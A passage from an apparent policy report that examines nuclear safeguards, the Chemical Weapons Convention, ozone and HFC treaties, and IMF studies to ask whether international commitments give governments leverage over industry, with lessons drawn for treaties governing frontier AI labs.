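| 1954 | Second Atomic Energy Act | They could build and run reactors under licence |
| 1964 | Private ownership law | They could own reactor fuel |
| 1980 | Inspection agreement with the IAEA takes effect | They had to admit IAEA inspectors if the agency chose their plant from a government list |
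| 2009 | Additional Protocol takes effect | More of them had to report what they made, exported and researched |

### Europe's ownership of nuclear fuel

In Western Europe, a treaty did create new control over private companies. France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded Euratom, an atomic energy community, by treaty in 1957. Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that companies in its member states produce or import for civilian purposes. The companies keep an unlimited right to use what they lawfully hold, so this ownership restricts them less than the American monopoly did. But a Euratom agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, and Euratom's own inspectors can enter plants.

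The European Commission can also punish a company directly. It can issue a warning, take away the company's nuclear material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a manufacturer in Lingen, West Germany, under outside management after the company mistakenly exported enriched uranium to the United States. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision.

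This case partly meets the three-part test. West German industry and its allies in the economic ministries had opposed a public monopoly on nuclear fuel. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer overruled his ministers' doubts about European integration, and the treaty gave the new community powers that West Germany probably would not have created alone. However, Adenauer accepted common ownership of fuel in order to get integration, and he probably did not want more control over nuclear companies for its own sake.

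An international commitment can reduce companies' independence without giving their own government more power over them. For example, according to a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State, Euratom had four facilities in 1967 that officials of the host countries could not inspect without Euratom's consent.

The timing probably helped. West Germany passed its own atomic energy law in December 1959, almost two years after the Euratom treaty took effect, and its companies had built little by then. This fits Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's argument that a commitment is worth more when it is made before investors have spent their money.

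### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards are the measures by which inspectors check that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. They start with bookkeeping. A plant operator records all the material that enters, leaves or changes form, and the government passes the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the books with the plant's own records, count containers, and weigh and sample some of the contents. They then work out whether anything is missing:

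material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should have 190 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 189.4, 0.6 kilograms is unaccounted for, and they must judge whether measurement error could explain the gap.

In a large plant, small measurement errors can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a first bomb with about 8 kilograms. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements are off by 1 percent, inspectors who check only the books cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms. They therefore also put seals on containers, which show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and install cameras where material might leave.

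The industry came to object mainly to how much these methods reveal about a plant. An inspector who knows how much material goes into each stage, and can look at the equipment, may learn how a process works and how efficient it is.

### Espionage and unequal burdens

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while the others promise never to acquire any. Article III requires only the non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, so West German, Italian and Japanese companies would have to admit inspectors while their American, British, French and Soviet competitors would not. American banks complained of a similar disadvantage against Japanese rivals in the 1980s.

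According to a declassified internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), compiled from 1968 onwards, West Germany and other Euratom members feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that the treaty would break up Euratom and give France a commercial advantage. A senior Italian diplomat predicted that investment in nuclear energy would move to France. Japan's ambassador said that his country's industry disliked the IAEA's existing inspection rules and that checking the flow of materials would be enough, without a right to inspect every facility.

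Euratom already had its own inspectors, and its members wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's work without repeating it. The Soviet Union dismissed this as self-inspection. American negotiators pointed out that a host country could veto individual inspectors. They also proposed giving inspectors only the access to facilities that they needed to check the material inside. The eventual solution, which grew out of a Soviet draft of September 1967, let countries negotiate with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This allowed Euratom to represent its members, although the treaty never named it.

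It is unclear how much the companies' objections mattered. The American agency suspected that some members of the West German government wanted to use the dispute over safeguards to defeat the treaty. It told the State Department that most of the trouble with allies came from the first two articles, which permanently barred them from nuclear weapons. The agency led the negotiations and was defending its own draft, so it had a motive to play down complaints about inspections. Still, its account is a reason to suspect that some of the complaints about espionage covered for a reluctance to give up the bomb, which was harder to admit.

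The US Congress wanted a stricter agreement, so the executive did not need a treaty to get around it. Senators favoured compulsory safeguards so strongly that negotiators feared a treaty without them might fail. When State Department officials suggested in December 1967 that the treaty merely recommend safeguards, the arms control agency answered that it had promised Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to keep negotiating for compulsory ones.

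The safeguards article also does poorly on the three-part test in West Germany. Foreign minister Willy Brandt was more moderate than some of his colleagues, but he wanted a treaty that preserved Euratom, not one that gave Bonn new power over German companies. Governments mostly argued on their companies' behalf, and they won them lasting protection in the IAEA's 1971 model inspection agreement, which limited routine inspections to agreed points in a plant and required the agency to protect commercial secrets.

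### Johnson's offer

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors once the treaty's safeguards were in use. He excluded only activities "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar promise two days later. The offer addressed the complaint about unequal burdens, because American companies could then be inspected just as their German and Japanese competitors would be.

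Johnson's announcement helped most with countries that were already close to agreement. Canada had said in September that it would reconsider its objections to the unequal rules if the United States and Britain accepted safeguards on their civilian plants. Brandt called the announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". Yet four days after the speech, West Germany would accept only one of three draft texts, and only with further assurances, while Italy accepted none. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors.

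Johnson offered the inspections as a concession to foreign governments in return for their acceptance of the treaty. He was not trying to gain power over the American companies that would undergo inspection, since the government already licensed and inspected their plants. The agreement that carried out his promise took effect only in 1980. It let the United States decide which plants to list and let the IAEA choose which of those to inspect. The agency usually had better uses for its inspectors than visiting a country known to have nuclear weapons.

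### The Additional Protocol

One of the officials who wanted to drop compulsory safeguards in 1967 warned that inspecting declared plants would not catch a country that built secret ones. This happened in Iraq, where inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the country had been running a weapons programme at undeclared sites, some close to buildings the IAEA had regularly inspected. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol to let inspectors look for undeclared activities. The protocol also requires countries to declare nuclear-related exports and other activities that a secret weapons programme would need, according to an American official's explanation published by the Acronym Institute.

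The United States signed its version of the protocol in June 1998, but American companies had no new duties for more than a decade. President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in May 2002, and the Senate consented in March 2004, with two conditions and eight understandings. Congress passed the implementing legislation in December 2006. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, an executive order in February 2008 gave the Commerce Department the power to write the rules for companies. The protocol took effect in January 2009.

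The United States may exclude any location, information or activity of direct national security significance, and the government decides what qualifies. U.S. law extends this exclusion to environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear material in dust, soil or water. They may not sample a wide area if doing so would give them access to such a location.

Companies also received protections. They can ask for managed access, which lets them cover equipment, remove papers or keep inspectors out of certain rooms, as long as the inspectors still see enough to answer their question. The information companies report is exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law. If a company refuses entry, officials must seek a warrant, as the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Marshall v. Barlow's* would suggest.

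Protecting sensitive information was expected to cost more than the inspections themselves. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that additional IAEA inspections in the United States would cost about $240,000 a year. Federal agencies would spend $20 million to $30 million to prepare, plus $10 million to $15 million a year, at least forty times the yearly cost of the inspections. Most of the agencies' spending would go toward protecting national security and companies' proprietary information.

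The protocol created new duties for private companies. For example, some makers of specialised equipment had to report their activities even though they handled no nuclear material and needed no nuclear licence. But the findings in the U.S. Code describe American participation as "completely voluntary" and as a way to show commitment to non-proliferation. The opposition that Arms Control Today reported came from the Defense Department, which was concerned about how far the oversight would reach. A State Department official told senators that inspections in the United States served a "political purpose", which was to persuade other countries to accept the protocol. The case therefore fails the first part of the test, since nobody in the government seems to have wanted the reports as a way to control American industry.

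### Resolution 1540

In October 2003, American and allied officials diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. A private engineering company in Malaysia had made the parts for a network run by A. Q. Khan, who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

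In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every member state to pass and enforce laws that ban private persons from making, acquiring or trading in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. The council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so no parliament voted on the obligation, although parliaments still had to pass the laws. Critics objected that a council of fifteen governments was legislating for the world.

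Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004. The United Arab Emirates, where the network had run a trading business, passed one in 2007, and Malaysia adopted a broad law on strategic trade in 2010. These laws gave the three governments powers over private exporters that they had lacked or held only in part.

The sequence is consistent with the resolution having an effect, but that effect is hard to separate from other causes. The scandal also embarrassed all three governments, and the United States pressed them directly. Malaysia waited six years, which suggests that the legal duty was not enough on its own. The resolution prescribed no penalty for delay and left each government to decide which laws were "appropriate" and "effective".

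The case is also weak on the first two parts of the test. Malaysia's government had itself been reluctant to burden its exporters, so foreign pressure changed its policy more than it helped it defeat opponents. In Pakistan, Khan had run a state laboratory, so the new law partly restrained the state's own scientists. Officials in either country who already wanted export controls could have used the resolution against reluctant colleagues, which would count as leverage, but the dates of the laws don't establish whether any did.

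### How far the comparison with AI goes

The American record suggests that where a state already controls an industry for security reasons, a treaty mostly determines who else may inspect it. Congress took away nuclear companies' independence in 1946 and restored part of it in 1954 and 1964. International inspections later reduced it slightly. The inspections may have done more to make governments accountable, because a state that admits inspectors has to explain gaps in its figures to an outside body.

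The American government built the first nuclear plants and owned what they produced, whereas private companies developed frontier AI with investors' money and sell it to the public. A government that wanted as much control over AI as the United States had over nuclear energy in 1946 would have to take it from companies that have customers and shareholders and can challenge the move in court. A treaty on AI could therefore change more than the nuclear agreements did in the United States, and the labs would have more reason to oppose it. Euratom is a better precedent in this respect, but it applied to an industry that had barely started.

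AI inspectors would also have to count different objects from nuclear inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the most advanced chips could play the role of nuclear material. Many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, while the dual-use nuclear goods that suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps seal them. But a trained model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the material balance would show nothing missing. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and acknowledges that his argument weakens if they do not.

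AI labs would have a stronger case for complaining of espionage than the German and Japanese companies did. A stolen reactor design is useful only to someone who can build a reactor, which takes years, but a rival that already had enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. Managed access might protect some secrets, but inspectors who test what a model can do need close access to the model itself.

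The national security exclusion would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Weapons plants and civilian power stations are mostly separate places, so the United States could open the power stations to inspectors and keep them out of the weapons plants. But an AI lab may sell the same model to the public and to the Defense Department. If the government could exclude any model with military uses, it could keep inspectors away from nearly all the most capable ones. Labs might seek military contracts to avoid international inspection, and would then depend more on the officials who decide what to exclude.

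## Case history: chemical weapons inspections and ozone rules

Nuclear inspectors visited an industry that governments already licensed, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, sends international inspectors into ordinary private factories. The main American trade association for chemical makers lobbied for it. In 1986, the largest producer of ozone-damaging chemicals had also asked for international limits on its own product. Some AI labs now ask for international rules too, so it matters whether governments in these cases gained power over companies or struck a bargain with them.

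### How the convention reaches a private plant

The convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers a large group of unlisted organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them might be able to switch to making weapons. In a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joseph Biden described what each group would mean for American companies.

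| Group | Examples | Who must report | Expected American total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin, VX, ricin | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
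| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

Companies above these thresholds had to file declarations. The form for the unscheduled group was three pages long and required a plant's location and rough output, but not the names of its chemicals. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries did not have to file.

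Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check some of the declared plants. In a routine inspection, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, they compare a plant's activities with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A challenge inspection begins when one member accuses another of a violation. It can target any site in the accused country, declared or not, and the accuser can withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

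The Commerce Department told senators in 1997 that it expected about 2,000 American sites to file declarations and about 40 a year to receive a routine inspection. Following the convention, regulations from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2021) limit inspections to 20 a year at American plants in the Schedule 3 and unscheduled groups combined. If the 1997 forecast was roughly right, a plant in those groups had at most about a 1 percent chance of a visit in any year.

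### What Congress added

The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but inspectors could not enter a private American plant against its owner's wishes until Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* eighteen months later. Prosecutors used the act's criminal provisions against Carol Anne Bond, but most of the act is about companies.

An owner may turn inspectors away "for any reason or no reason", but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue one promptly if an official swears that the plant has to report and that the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, so the government must show probable cause that someone has broken the law. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official, had warned senators that the government might be unable to meet this standard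 in time, because the accusing country does not have to supply such evidence. A company that wilfully blocks an authorised inspection risks a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

The act protects trade secrets. If an inspector takes or leaks confidential information, the company can sue the United States for compensation. Once the company has produced basic evidence of the loss, the government has to disprove the claim. An official who knowingly discloses such information can go to prison for five years. If the government has to pay because of a foreign inspector's conduct, it must impose sanctions on that person for at least ten years, and on any foreign company that knowingly helped to obtain the secret. Inspectors may not look at research, pricing or sales data unless the convention requires it, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.

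Another clause lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception. It lets a country shield sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection but not turn the inspectors away. Only the president can invoke the clause, so a company depends on him for this protection.

Congress also narrowed the convention's reach through the 1998 act that implemented it, although senators could not rewrite the convention itself. Biden had told his colleagues that the proposed international rule would exempt mixtures with less than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The act exempted mixtures with less than 80 percent.

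### Why the big chemical companies wanted inspections

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's members, just under 200 in number, held more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for making basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate committee that the association had worked on the treaty with Republican and Democratic administrations for twenty years. It began with many of the objections that other companies were still making in 1997, above all about confidential information. It helped write the rules for inspections and records, then tested them repeatedly in real plants. Webber said the industry had achieved its main goal of protecting business secrets.

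The companies also had a trade reason to support the convention, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it. American negotiators had insisted on these limits under Reagan and Bush to punish countries that refused to join, but by 1997 the limits threatened American exporters. Webber warned in a letter, reproduced in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the Senate rejected the treaty. American companies already faced strict export controls, so they also stood to gain from a treaty that made foreign competitors accept similar ones. That gain came slowly. BIS reported in 2006 that fewer than 40 percent of the convention's 178 members had adopted the national measures it required.

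Governments needed the chemical industry's help to ban chemical weapons. Chemical companies from around the world endorsed a ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra, and IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, considers industry support critical to ratification in many countries. Goldman, an American official, said in a 2002 speech that the Chemical Weapons Convention would never have entered into force without that support.

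### The companies that objected

Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that the association did not speak for most of the businesses affected. He put their number at 3,000 to 8,000. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, argued that large companies could cope with the paperwork, which gave them "a sort of barrier to entry" against smaller ones.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made the most specific complaint. Dixie produced no scheduled chemicals but would have to declare its unscheduled ones and might then face inspections. Large companies mostly make standard products by methods that anyone can license, so an inspector learns little of value from them. Dixie made specialised chemicals in small batches by methods that only it knew, and an inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the temperatures, pressures,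 catalysts and reaction times.

American trial inspections suggest that the fear was reasonable. Bailey told the committee about tests at two industrial plants, where chemists analysed samples with a standard laboratory instrument. At one, they could detect a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of how the plant made it. OTA, a research office that served Congress, had concluded in an earlier study that any inspection strict enough to verify compliance would put some secrets at risk, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing.

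Other objections were weaker. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, said he would postpone a large expansion because of the treaty, although plastics makers were exempt from reporting and routine inspections. Sterling Chemicals' chief executive wrote to Helms that a single inspection would cost at least $200,000, but the company's vice chairman had just signed the trade association's letter of support. Small companies were divided too, and an association of more than 260 mostly small chemical makers supported ratification.

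The first inspection of a private American plant took place in May 2000. BIS (2008) announced that companies had reported no loss of confidential information. This is some evidence that the protections worked, because a company that noticed a loss could claim compensation. However, the bureau hosts the inspections and has an interest in saying that nothing was lost, and a company may never discover that someone has copied its process.

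### Leverage or a bargain?

Three American administrations wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it changed the outcome, because there was no separate American proposal to admit foreign inspectors to private chemical plants. Whether anyone was blocking the measure depends on which opponents are counted, but the largest companies were not blocking it by the time it reached the Senate. They had agreed to open their plants to inspectors in return for influence over the rules, protection of their secrets and continued access to foreign markets.

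The treaty gave the administration some leverage over its opponents in the Senate. Helms, Senator Jon Kyl and most of the Republican leadership sponsored a milder bill that would have made it a crime for Americans to produce poison gas but would not have admitted international inspectors. A milder bill can defeat a stricter treaty, but this one was less appealing because a domestic law could not protect exporters from the treaty's trade limits. Rejecting the treaty would have hurt a large industry with plants in many states, and the industry was telling senators so.

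The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, but its opponents won concessions. Helms had complained that the administration would not require criminal warrants for challenge inspections, and the 1998 act required them. Sterling had worried that environmental and workplace safety officials would use the visits to look for other violations. The act bars those officials from accompanying the inspectors and sends an FBI agent instead. Other agencies can still receive information from an inspection to enforce the law, but their own experts cannot see the plant during the visit. The inspections therefore made companies more accountable to an international body but did little to strengthen oversight by their existing regulators.

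### West Germany after Rabta

West Germany tightened its controls on chemical companies before the convention existed, and met more resistance. In 1984 the government began to require licences for exports of whole chemical plants that could make weapons. Its main target was Karl Kolb, a company supplying Iraq, but the company sued over its blocked shipments and won.

A larger scandal followed when the United States accused another company, Imhausen-Chemie, of helping Libya build a poison gas factory at Rabta. Reagan raised the matter with Chancellor Helmut Kohl in November 1988, according to an opinion article in The New York Times. The West German government at first denied the charge, then acknowledged in January 1989 that there were "indications" it was true, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Weapons of Ill Repute*. The government's own report to parliament, condensed in the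 Congressional Record's *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), listed warnings going back to April 1980.

In February 1989 the West German cabinet tightened the licensing rules for chemical plants and extended them to plants that could make biological weapons. *Update on German Export Control Legislation* (Nowack and Zagaris, 1989) found that concern among the public and legislators in both countries had sped up new laws. But a bill to punish Germans who helped to make poison gas abroad missed its planned start date of 1 January 1990. JTA's *Politics Delay West German Law to Bar Export of Lethal Chemicals* (1990) reported that the governing parties had not put it to a vote and had defeated a rival bill from the opposition Social Democrats. When further measures passed in February 1991, a leading Social Democrat told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his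 party had long demanded them.

A party in parliament wanted a stricter law, but the governing coalition was holding it up. Foreign pressure very probably changed the outcome, since the German government had received warnings for years and acted within weeks of the public accusation. But it had made no new international promise that required these controls. In January 1989 it had joined other countries in Paris in reaffirming a 1925 ban on the use of chemical weapons, which did not regulate exporters. The episode shows that an ally can exert pressure through public exposure even without a commitment. It also gave the German government more power over its exporters than American officials gained over chemical makers through the convention, because the exporters were in no position to bargain.

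### How DuPont came to support ozone limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had about half of American production capacity and a quarter of the world's, argued that regulation should wait for better science.

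The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while European companies continued to sell CFCs for use in sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because the United States acted alone. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them. The agency then let the proposal lapse.

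The Natural Resources Defense Council, which later brought the methyl bromide case against the EPA, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to act on CFCs. In May 1986 a federal judge approved a settlement that required the EPA to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate them. The agency could still decide not to, but the Clean Air Act required it to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health. Two State Department lawyers, Colson and Kennedy, judged in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (1987) that a court would not uphold a refusal to act, given what the EPA had already put on record about the danger.

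On 16 September 1986, four months after the settlement, the Alliance dropped its blanket opposition to controls and accepted that governments should consider a global limit on the growth of CFC production. Within days, DuPont issued a statement supporting a protocol to limit emissions worldwide. It argued that only international cooperation would work, and that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if there were an incentive to make them. It also asked the EPA to form a committee that included producers and whose conclusions could guide American negotiators.

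Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change partly to fear of domestic rules. DuPont's environmental manager and the Alliance's director believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont also expected to benefit, because CFCs had become a low-profit product, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. DuPont itself says that it followed the science. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont's researchers calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause serious losses of ozone. These pressures all arrived within about a year, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

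The threat that the United States would regulate CFCs on its own was believable. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concluded that limiting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty that would cut production by at least half, and both chambers had bills that would have made the United States cut production by up to 95 percent on its own.

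### An argument that worked in both directions

Within the Reagan administration, the State Department and the EPA wanted firm cuts, while the Interior Department and the White House science office opposed going beyond 20 percent. Benedick (1987), the chief American negotiator, advised the deputy secretary of state on how to win the argument in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. He listed the lawsuit and the bills in Congress as reasons to keep negotiating for a strong treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz used the same reasoning in a letter to the attorney general, calling unilateral American controls "the worst possible outcome" for American industry and consumers.

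Shultz also argued that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad, because its ambassadors had spent months urging other governments to accept cuts. West Germany and Japan had already asked whether Washington was changing its position. Carter's economic officials had used the Bonn pledge in a similar way, but Shultz was relying on a negotiating position rather than a promise the president had already made.

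In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the century. Reagan praised the preceding "negotiations among representatives of the business and environmental communities" in a statement quoted in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024). DuPont's support was limited, and that same month a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need for cuts because CFCs posed "no imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

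In December 1987 the EPA proposed domestic rules that matched the treaty. Its head, Lee Thomas, had earlier called for a 95 percent cut but said new research had persuaded him that 50 percent was enough. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported that the Alliance praised the proposal. If the treaty talks had failed, the Clean Air Act would probably still have forced the agency to regulate, perhaps more strictly. The treaty therefore does badly on the third part of the test for American companies. The government already had legal power over them, and its threat to use that power led them to support a treaty that also bound their European competitors.

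The companies could not keep the rules from going beyond what they had accepted. After a scientific panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. The protocol set only a minimum, so Congress and the president were free to go further. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell. President George H. W. Bush brought the American phase-out forward to 1995, five years ahead of the treaty's revised date.

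### The Kigali Amendment: statute first, treaty second

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to an amendment to phase most of them down. The Obama administration supported the amendment but left office before the Senate considered it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not use its ozone programme to make companies that had already switched to HFCs replace them. The amendment did not fill this gap in the agency's powers because the Senate had not yet approved it.

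In December 2020, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act as part of a large spending law. The act directed the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036, in line with the Kigali Amendment's schedule. The Senate did not approve the amendment until September 2022, by 69 votes to 27, according to GCCA's *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Kigali Amendment*. By then, approval had little direct legal effect at home, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions*.

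Companies wanted both the statute and ratification. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which had campaigned against CFC limits under an earlier name, said that the statute was important but that American companies also needed ratification to be competitive, according to OPB's *The U.S. ratifies treaty to phase down HFCs* (2022). Business groups cited a University of Maryland forecast of 33,000 new manufacturing jobs, which the Congressional Record (2022) repeats. Republican supporters stressed competition with China. In *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*, Senator Kennedy of Louisiana said the vote defended American innovation and countered China's rise.

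Ratification in 2022 could not have given the government leverage over the HFC makers, because they supported it and the statute already bound them. The 2016 agreement may have influenced the outcome earlier, because it gave Congress a ready-made schedule and gave companies a reason to expect that foreign markets would close to HFCs. But the industry that had to comply was using the agreement to persuade Congress, rather than the government using it to put pressure on the industry.

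### When firms ask for international rules

A lab that calls for an international agreement may be sincere but also prefer it to the domestic law it would otherwise face. DuPont preferred a compromise among dozens of governments to faster American cuts. Its request was useful to the government because domestic regulation was a real threat. A lab that makes the same request where no domestic rule is likely gives up little, since negotiations can take years and may fail. Officials can test the lab's commitment by asking whether it will also support a national statute now, as the HFC makers did in 2020.

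The ozone case also suggests that a government could pass a domestic law before it negotiates. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act on reasonable evidence of danger, and it let an environmental group go to court when the agency delayed. A similar AI statute could require a regulator to decide by a fixed date whether to limit models with certain dangerous abilities. Labs would then have a reason to seek an agreement that also covered their foreign rivals. Without such a law, a government that wants the labs' support has to make concessions to them in the agreement.

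Companies make good allies only for rules they expect to profit from. DuPont could sell a more expensive replacement for CFCs. Compulsory tests could similarly favour labs that already run them, and smaller developers would have grounds to complain, as Rumsfeld did, about barriers to entry. Labs' support for testing rules is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on development, which would give them no substitute to sell.

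Frontier labs have secrets to protect, as Dixie Chemical did, and would probably ask for at least the protections that Congress gave chemical companies in 1998. These included compensation for leaks and a ban on other regulators attending inspections. A government could agree to compensation without giving up much oversight, but the ban would keep out the officials best placed to notice whether a lab was breaking domestic rules.

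## Statistical studies and survey experiments: does the tactic work?

Banking, nuclear energy and chemicals provide only a handful of cases. Other researchers have looked for the tactic in data on many governments or tested its effect on thousands of survey respondents. There is fair evidence that leaders with domestic opponents seek international commitments. It is harder to establish whether those commitments then change policy, because governments already inclined to act are the most likely to sign.

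### The selection problem

This selection problem can make a useless agreement look effective. Suppose 50 of 100 governments plan a reform, and 40 of those 50 sign the agreement, while only 10 of the other 50 do. Suppose 90 percent of the planners carry out the reform and 10 percent of the others do, whether or not they signed. Then 37 of the 50 signers reform, compared with 13 of the 50 non-signers. The agreement seems to raise the rate of reform from 26 to 74 percent, although it had no effect.

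The first part of the three-part test makes the problem worse, because governments that already wanted a measure are the most likely to have adopted it anyway.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Vreeland, in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), compares the IMF to a doctor. People who visit doctors are sicker than average, so a careless comparison would suggest that doctors make people ill. Comparing only equally ill people can make doctors look more effective than they are, because those who see one may also be more determined to get well. A government's equivalent of that determination is "political will", which nobody can measure directly.

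Some governments sign treaties for the publicity. Senegal and Morocco signed investment treaties with the United States in the 1980s and had still not ratified them by 1990. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (Chilton and Linos, 2021) reports that an American official told senators both governments were waiting for a suitable ceremony. A study that counts such signatures as commitments will underestimate the effect serious commitments can have.

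### Governments that bring in the IMF

IMF loans are a good place to look for the tactic because a government can agree to one without a vote in the legislature. The finance minister sends the Fund a letter promising specific policy changes, and the Fund's board approves it. If legislators then refuse to pass the changes, the country may lose the loan, and creditors and investors who rely on the Fund's judgment may pull out too.

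In *Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements*, Vreeland (2004) tested whether governments with more opponents are more likely to use the IMF. He counted "veto players", the parties and institutions that can block a policy change, in 179 countries from 1975 to 1996. After controlling for national income, he estimated that the chance of a country being in an IMF programme rose from 23 percent with one veto player to 41 percent with three or four, then fell to 35 percent with five.

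Vreeland's explanation is that a government with many opponents has more use for outside pressure, but the IMF prefers governments that can carry out what they agree to. He estimated both preferences in a smaller set of 437 observations. As the number of veto players rises from one to three, the chance that the government wants a new agreement rises from 16 to 49 percent, and the chance that the IMF wants one drops from 54 to 21 percent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a deal of about 9 percent with one veto player, 11 percent with two and 10 percent with three. On these figures, the governments with the most reason to use the tactic are hardly more likely than others to get an agreement. Other countries could be similarly wary of a president who sought an AI treaty to get around Congress.

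The case studies accompanying the statistics include a success and a failure. Uruguay's president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, signed an IMF agreement in 1990 although the country had strong reserves and did not need a loan. He wanted economic reforms that his coalition, and eventually his own party, opposed. A majority of legislators denounced him but reluctantly voted for measures the Fund demanded. In Nigeria, officials admitted in 1983 that they wanted the IMF to help them "get the alibis to persuade the politicians of what we need to do". The Fund insisted on a devaluation that President Shehu Shagari could not push through, and the talks failed. The military government that overthrew him then decreed most of the reforms without an IMF agreement.

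Vreeland's estimates have weak points. IMF talks are private, so he had to infer who wanted an agreement from the agreements that resulted. He also counted veto players without considering what they wanted. When he compared each country only with itself over time and controlled for its economic conditions, only 340 observations remained and the effect of veto players was no longer statistically significant.

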